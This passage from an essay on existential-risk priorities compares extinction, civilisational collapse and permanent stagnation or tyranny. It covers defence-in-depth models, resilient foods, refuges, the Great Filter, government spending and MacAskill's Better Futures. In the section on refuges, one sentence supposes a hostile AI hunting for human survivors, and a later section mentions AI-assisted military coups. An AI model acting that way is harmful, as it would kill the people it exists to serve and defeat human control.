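That plateau could be better than our present prospects. If humanity has a 50 per cent chance of a great future and will otherwise die out, its expected value is 0.5, and a secure plateau would raise this to 0.9. The plateau has to be secure, because a world that stopped at today's level and kept its present weapons might last only a few centuries. The argument therefore supports a plateau that removes the main dangers, but it gives us little reason to worry less about a collapse that leaves people hungry and ill, even if it lasts just as long.

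The philosopher Robert Adams offered a different reason to care about the future, which Bostrom sets out alongside the utilitarian one. Adams saw humanity as engaged in a vast shared project that includes the search for a more just society, scientific knowledge, art, particular cultural traditions and the raising of children. Continuity matters to this project, as it does to a single life. Extinction would end the project, whereas in an endless dark age people would still raise children, make music and argue about justice, though much of science would be gone. On this view, even a temporary dark age would do lasting damage, because it would destroy languages, books and customs we had reason to preserve, and a later civilisation that reached the stars would not make up for their loss.

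Bostrom also gives a reason for keeping the future open that does not require choosing between these theories. We may be badly wrong about what is valuable, so we should preserve humanity's ability to work this out and act on the answer. Extinction destroys that ability. A dark age with a fair chance of recovery preserves some of it, though the people who eventually used it might have very different values from ours. On an unbreakable plateau, people might still discover what a good future would contain, but they could do little to create it if it required technology they were never allowed to develop.

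## Which risks should be reduced first?

Preventing large disasters, such as nuclear war, usually comes first because it reduces the risk of both extinction and collapse. Many other measures reduce only one of these risks, so we have to compare those measures.

Suppose a collapse costs a fraction c of what extinction costs, where c depends on the chance of recovery and on humanity's prospects afterwards. If the same money could lower the probability of extinction by x or the probability of collapse by y, working on collapse is better when

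c × y > x, or y / x > 1/c

Work on collapse has to lower the probability by more than ten times as much if c is 0.10, but only by about 1.8 times as much if c is 0.55.

Suppose the risk this century is 2 per cent for extinction and 10 per cent for collapse, and the same money would reduce either risk by a hundredth of its size. Spending it on collapse would then lower the risk by five times as many percentage points, which would do less good than spending it on extinction if c is 0.10 and more good if c is 0.55. Anyone who thinks extinction deserves nearly all the effort must therefore believe that recovery would go well, or that collapse is not much more likely or easier to prevent than extinction.

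An unbreakable tyranny allows no recovery. If life under it is worth little, then c, the loss as a fraction of the loss from extinction, is close to 1, and reducing the risk of such a tyranny by one percentage point is worth nearly as much as reducing the risk of extinction by the same amount. For someone who counts only people alive today, c is roughly the share of them who would die.

### Prevention, response and resilience

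Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a disaster from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. A danger has to get through all three, so its chance of causing extinction is

p = d × g × e

where d is the chance that the disaster happens, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe then leads to extinction.

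Halving any of the three probabilities halves p, so we should compare how many times the same money could halve each one. A probability close to 1 is often hard to halve. For example, a large asteroid strike would almost certainly have global effects, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food than on containing the damage. With a large enough budget, it is best to reduce all three probabilities, because the cheapest ways to reduce each one soon run out.

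Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat an unrecovered collapse as a slow extinction, in which some later danger kills people who have lost the ability to deal with it. To apply the rule above, it is easier to let e cover only quick extinction and to let k be the chance that a global catastrophe causes a collapse. The expected long-term loss is then

d × g × (e + ck)

Halving d or g halves the total loss, but halving e halves only the part due to extinction. If e is 1 per cent and k is 30 per cent, extinction accounts for a quarter of the loss when c is 0.10 but only about 6 per cent when c is 0.55.

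| Measure | Layer | Extinction | Collapse | Plateau or tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing nuclear war and engineered pandemics | Prevention | Helps | Helps | Little effect |
| Detecting new diseases early | Response | Helps | Helps | Little effect |
| Food that needs no sunlight | Resilience | Helps a little | Helps | Little effect |
| Self-sufficient refuges | Resilience | Helps | Helps only if they preserve skills and tools | Little effect |
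| Stores of knowledge and seed, accessible coal | Resilience | Little effect | Helps recovery | Little effect |
| Support for research and larger families | None | Uncertain | Little effect | Helps against a plateau |
| Limits on concentrated power | Prevention | Uncertain | Uncertain | Helps against tyranny |

A collapse can also make extinction more likely by weakening every layer of defence at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that two catastrophes in quick succession might kill everyone even if neither would alone.

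### Food without sunlight

If smoke or ash blocked the sun, people could still eat mushrooms grown on dead trees, or bacteria that feed on methane. An early study, *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food in the United States* (2017), put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 0.3 per cent a year, and the chance that such a war would cause mass starvation in the United States at about 20 per cent. It estimated that planning, research and development for such foods would cost at most $20,000 per American life saved.

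In *Long Term Cost-effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* (2022), Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues compared work on resilient foods with research on the safety of artificial general intelligence. They ran one model on answers from a survey of risk researchers and another on Sandberg's estimates. They were at least 84 per cent confident that resilient foods would do more for the long-term future per dollar. To reverse the result, they had to set the three to five most important inputs to pessimistic values at the same time.

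Three reviewers evaluated the paper for the Unjournal, which publishes assessments of research. One objected that the paper assumed about $86 million of preparation could prevent roughly 40 per cent of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war, an assumption the reviewer called "prima facie absurd". The model also seemed to assume that food distribution would survive the war. A quarter of the people surveyed were Sandberg's co-authors. Because the paper compared resilient foods only with AI safety, a mediocre case for resilient foods could look strong if the case for AI safety was weak.

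The authors agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low, and said they wanted to attract more money to resilient foods, not take it from AI safety. Their median estimate was that each dollar would raise the potential of the far future by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so $100 million would raise it by 2 per cent. They estimated that this is about 10,000 times as cost-effective as the last dollar spent by Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, whose marginal spending they put at $200 trillion per world saved. Such a large gap suggests a mistake in the model, but resilient foods could be far less cost-effective than the authors think and still be worth funding.

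The research group CEARCH considered a smaller project, a pilot study of a single resilient food. Its *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* estimates that each $100,000 spent would save the equivalent of 10,000 years of healthy life, about 14 times as much as a donation to one of the charity evaluator GiveWell's top charities. The report also estimates a 53 per cent chance that the project would do less good than such a donation, so the high estimate probably depends on a minority of cases in which the pilot would be extremely valuable.

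Researchers have since studied whether people could live on such food. In *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, Asal, García Martínez and colleagues (2025) modelled cheap diets for low-income regions and found shortfalls of calcium, iodine and vitamin B12, which they propose to reduce by fortifying food. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade* (2025) examines how a city of median size could feed itself if trade stopped. In a normal climate, 292 square metres of peas grown on small urban plots could meet one person's energy and protein needs. Frost-resistant sugar beet and spinach would require 344 square metres per person, or about 34 square kilometres for 100,000 people. A nuclear winter would require more land, because the calculation uses ordinary yields.

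### Refuges, islands and the means to rebuild

The philosopher Karim Jebari has proposed underground refuges that are isolated, self-sufficient and always occupied. Constant occupation matters because a disease with a long incubation period might infect people before they knew they had to take shelter. Nick Beckstead doubts that new refuges would add much, since isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already offer some of the same protection. Rodriguez's analysis supports Beckstead for disasters that leave many scattered survivors. Refuges would be more useful against an infection that reached almost every community. They would do much less against a hostile AI that was looking for survivors.

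A whole country can also serve as a refuge. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 152 documents on how well different places would cope with nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, pandemics and the loss of electricity. It finds no place resilient to every global catastrophe. Australia is resilient to the widest range, but would still need trade and international cooperation. This result is based partly on how often the literature mentions each country's strengths, so it is not a definitive ranking.

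The strengths that appear most often are isolation, the ability to grow enough food, good government and decentralised systems. Some of these conflict. An isolated island can keep disease out more easily but may be unable to make its own fuel or machine parts. A large industrial base also helps, because factories such as paper mills and breweries could switch to making food. Good government may matter more than geography. During the Covid-19 pandemic, more democratic island nations controlled their borders more effectively and had fewer deaths.

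Stores of knowledge and accessible coal would not make a collapse less likely, but they would lower c by making recovery more likely. Suppose that the chance of collapse this century is 10 per cent and that a recovered civilisation would have prospects as good as ours. Raising the chance of recovery from 90 to 95 per cent would lower c from 0.10 to 0.05. This is worth as much as lowering the risk of extinction by half a percentage point:

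0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005

MacAskill's estimates in *What We Owe the Future* imply that leaving the accessible coal in the ground would do at least this much. Closing coal-fired power stations also limits climate change, so the benefit for recovery doesn't have to justify the whole cost on its own.

We can estimate the value of a store of knowledge in the same way. If it raised the chance of recovery by only a hundredth of a percentage point, that would be equivalent to reducing extinction risk by one in 100,000. At $200 trillion per world saved, that is worth $2 billion. Durable manuals would matter most during a slow recovery, when nearly all ordinary books would have rotted, while seed stores would matter most in the first few years, if hungry survivors had eaten the seed they needed to plant.

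### Sustaining progress and limiting power

Supporting larger families and more research would mainly help prevent a plateau, but it looks like a poor use of money for that purpose. Family incentives have achieved little, and AI may be able to do research long before depopulation could stop progress. General support for research speeds up dangerous technologies as well as protective ones, so its effect on extinction risk is uncertain. Research on vaccines or disease detection is a better choice because it directly reduces the risk of both extinction and collapse.

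Limits on concentrated power address a failure that could be permanent. In the Forethought essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) notes that many people work against autocracy in general, but very few try to prevent AI-assisted military coups. He thinks this neglected work may be among the most effective. It could also avoid part of the dilemma over global coordination, since governments can cooperate against dangerous weapons without letting any one person control an automated army.

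The obstacles are mainly political. A foundation can pay for protective equipment without anyone's agreement, but only governments can decide who commands their armed forces. The rules for settling space may require international agreement. MacAskill thinks the likely default is "seizers keepers", where whichever country or company seizes resources first keeps them indefinitely.

### Should the Great Filter change our priorities?

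If much of the Great Filter lies ahead, the danger most likely to stop us is one that has stopped almost every other civilisation. This seems a reason to worry less about asteroids, which some civilisations would escape, and more about failures that meet the three tests for a filter. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) thought the most likely future filter was a technology that nearly all advanced civilisations discover and that almost always leads to disaster.

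Carl Shulman's reply, in *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012), begins with a story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death tells the man he will come for him tomorrow, so the man flees to Aleppo. Death finds him there, having known all along that they would meet in Aleppo. If almost every civilisation fails, hardly any can have adopted a strategy that works, so our adopting a strategy is strong evidence that it will fail.

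Suppose M civilisations reached our stage and a fraction a of them adopted the same strategy. Since the sky is empty, the strategy probably gave each of them a chance of expanding not much more than 1/(Ma). If half of a million civilisations tried it, each probably had little more than a two in a million chance. Merely knowing about the Great Filter does not help, because many other civilisations would have known about it too.

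Shulman allows that a strategy might work if a bizarre fluke had made it available to us and to almost no other civilisation. If only one civilisation in a million could use it, M × a is 1, and the empty sky doesn't limit how well it works. A strategy that many civilisations could use might also improve our chances, for example from one in ten million to one in a million, but we would still almost certainly fail.

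Turchin and Yampolskiy, in *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggest that we could escape the pattern by acting at random, for example by tossing coins to decide which technologies to abandon, in the hope of missing the one that destroys everybody. But random choice can't be very effective either. If there had been 100 civilisations and it had saved one in ten, we should see about ten of them. In the forum version of the proposal, the estimated chance of success is therefore at best about one in 100, using around seven coin tosses. We would also lose a great deal by abandoning useful technologies at random if there were no filter ahead.

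Shulman's argument applies only if there were many civilisations like ours and nearly all of them failed after reaching our stage. If we are the first in the visible universe, nobody else has tested our strategies. Suppose these two possibilities are equally likely, and a plan would raise our chance of expanding by one percentage point if we are the first, but by at most two in a million if there were a million others. Its expected benefit is about half a percentage point, almost all of it from the case in which we are the first. The same calculation applies to other strategies that many civilisations would adopt, so the Great Filter lowers the value of all of them by about the same proportion and hardly changes their ranking.

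The argument also concerns only expansion into space. We would see no sign of civilisations that avoided nuclear war and lived quietly for a million years, so the lack of visible civilisations is not evidence that preventing nuclear war is futile.

The forum post *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* gives a reason to pay more attention to a filter ahead of us. It recommends judging a choice by its results in every universe that contains people in our situation. Effort against future filters is wasted in universes where the filter came early, but universes where it comes late contain more civilisations at our stage. If each of a million civilisations improved its chance of expanding by one in a million, the total gain would average one extra expansion, which is more than a single civilisation would gain from an improvement of one percentage point. One reader replied that they mainly wanted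 to help themselves and their own descendants, and gains to other civilisations are irrelevant to that goal.

Someone who accepts this reasoning would still not know what to do about the largest candidate risks. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson could not say whether more or less world government would make a future filter less likely.

### What do governments and funders do?

*Democratising Risk* reports that philanthropists have given hundreds of millions of dollars to institutions that focus on existential risk. Economists can justify spending far more. In a May 2026 lecture, *The economics of human extinction*, the Australian minister Andrew Leigh cited calculations by Jones in which spending 1 per cent of GDP every year to reduce existential risk from AI can be worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. In Jones's baseline case, the figure is above 8 per cent.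 One per cent of US GDP is about $300 billion, or 3,000 times Ord's $100 million estimate of the whole world's spending on existential risk in 2020.

Leigh gives three reasons why governments spend so little on reducing these risks. Future people have the most to lose, but they can't vote or pay for protection. Each country can leave others to pay. Companies and governments gain profits or power from developing dangerous technologies, while much of the benefit of making those technologies safe goes to others.

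Countries often fail to prepare even for familiar disasters. Leigh points out that many rich countries were short of protective equipment and tests in early 2020, despite warnings from SARS, Ebola and other outbreaks. MacAskill thinks the world is not much better prepared for another pandemic than it was before Covid-19.

Jones's calculation depends on the deaths of people alive now. It would therefore justify spending about 90 per cent as much to prevent a disaster that killed 90 per cent of people as to prevent extinction, if the two were equally likely. Since such a disaster is probably more likely than extinction, governments that care mainly about their own citizens have good reason to concentrate on preventing it.

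Philanthropists who care about the distant future have usually prioritized extinction. According to MacAskill, AI safety and work on biological risks have attracted much more money and attention in recent years. Denkenberger's and Arepo's estimates of c suggest that collapse deserves a larger share. Denkenberger's estimate for a fall to a preindustrial state is 0.27, which makes work to prevent that fall the better choice if it lowers the probability of the fall by more than 3.7 times as much as work on extinction would lower the probability of extinction.

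### Is survival enough?

MacAskill argues that people who care about the distant future should pay more attention to how good it will be if humanity survives. *Better Futures* treats the value of the future as a product:

value = chance of survival × quality of the future if we survive

MacAskill suggests that humanity has a more than 80 per cent chance of survival, meaning that it avoids a near-total loss of value this century. But he suggests that the quality of the future may be below 10 per cent of what the best feasible future would achieve, because a very good future is a narrow target and people may not aim for it.

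If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and the future would then achieve 10 per cent of the best feasible value, making survival certain would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent of that value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. Because the two factors are multiplied, raising the lower one to 100 per cent always adds more. Someone who thinks that any free and comfortable future would achieve 90 per cent of what is possible should therefore put survival first, since making it certain would add 18 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for perfecting the future.

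MacAskill adds that the worlds we save from extinction may be worse than average. Suppose our world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, it has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and a future quality of 19 per cent. If it is badly run, the risk is 38 per cent and the quality is 1 per cent. If we prevent a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that our world is badly run. The expected quality of the future we have saved is then 1.9 per cent, about a fifth of the 10 per cent we would get by averaging the two cases equally.

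MacAskill also estimates that work on the quality of the future is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival. But such work may not succeed. Some of it needs international agreement, and people may oppose changes that benefit later generations but make their own lives worse. Early work on distant questions such as space settlement may turn out to be irrelevant, or may not produce results before superintelligent AI arrives. MacAskill therefore claims only that improving the future is about as important as ensuring survival, and is not confident that it matters more.

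MacAskill recommends aiming for "viatopia" rather than one ideal future. Viatopia is a condition from which society can guide itself towards a very good outcome, whatever that turns out to be. Existential risk would be low, and many futures and moral views would still be possible. Permanent stagnation would rule out viatopia, even if people were content.

MacAskill's argument also makes collapse look worse. He believes that the world is more democratic today than we should expect if history were rerun, and that survivors of a global catastrophe would be less trusting, cooperative and open-minded. They might recover our technology and still build a much worse future, so c could be large even if recovery were almost certain.
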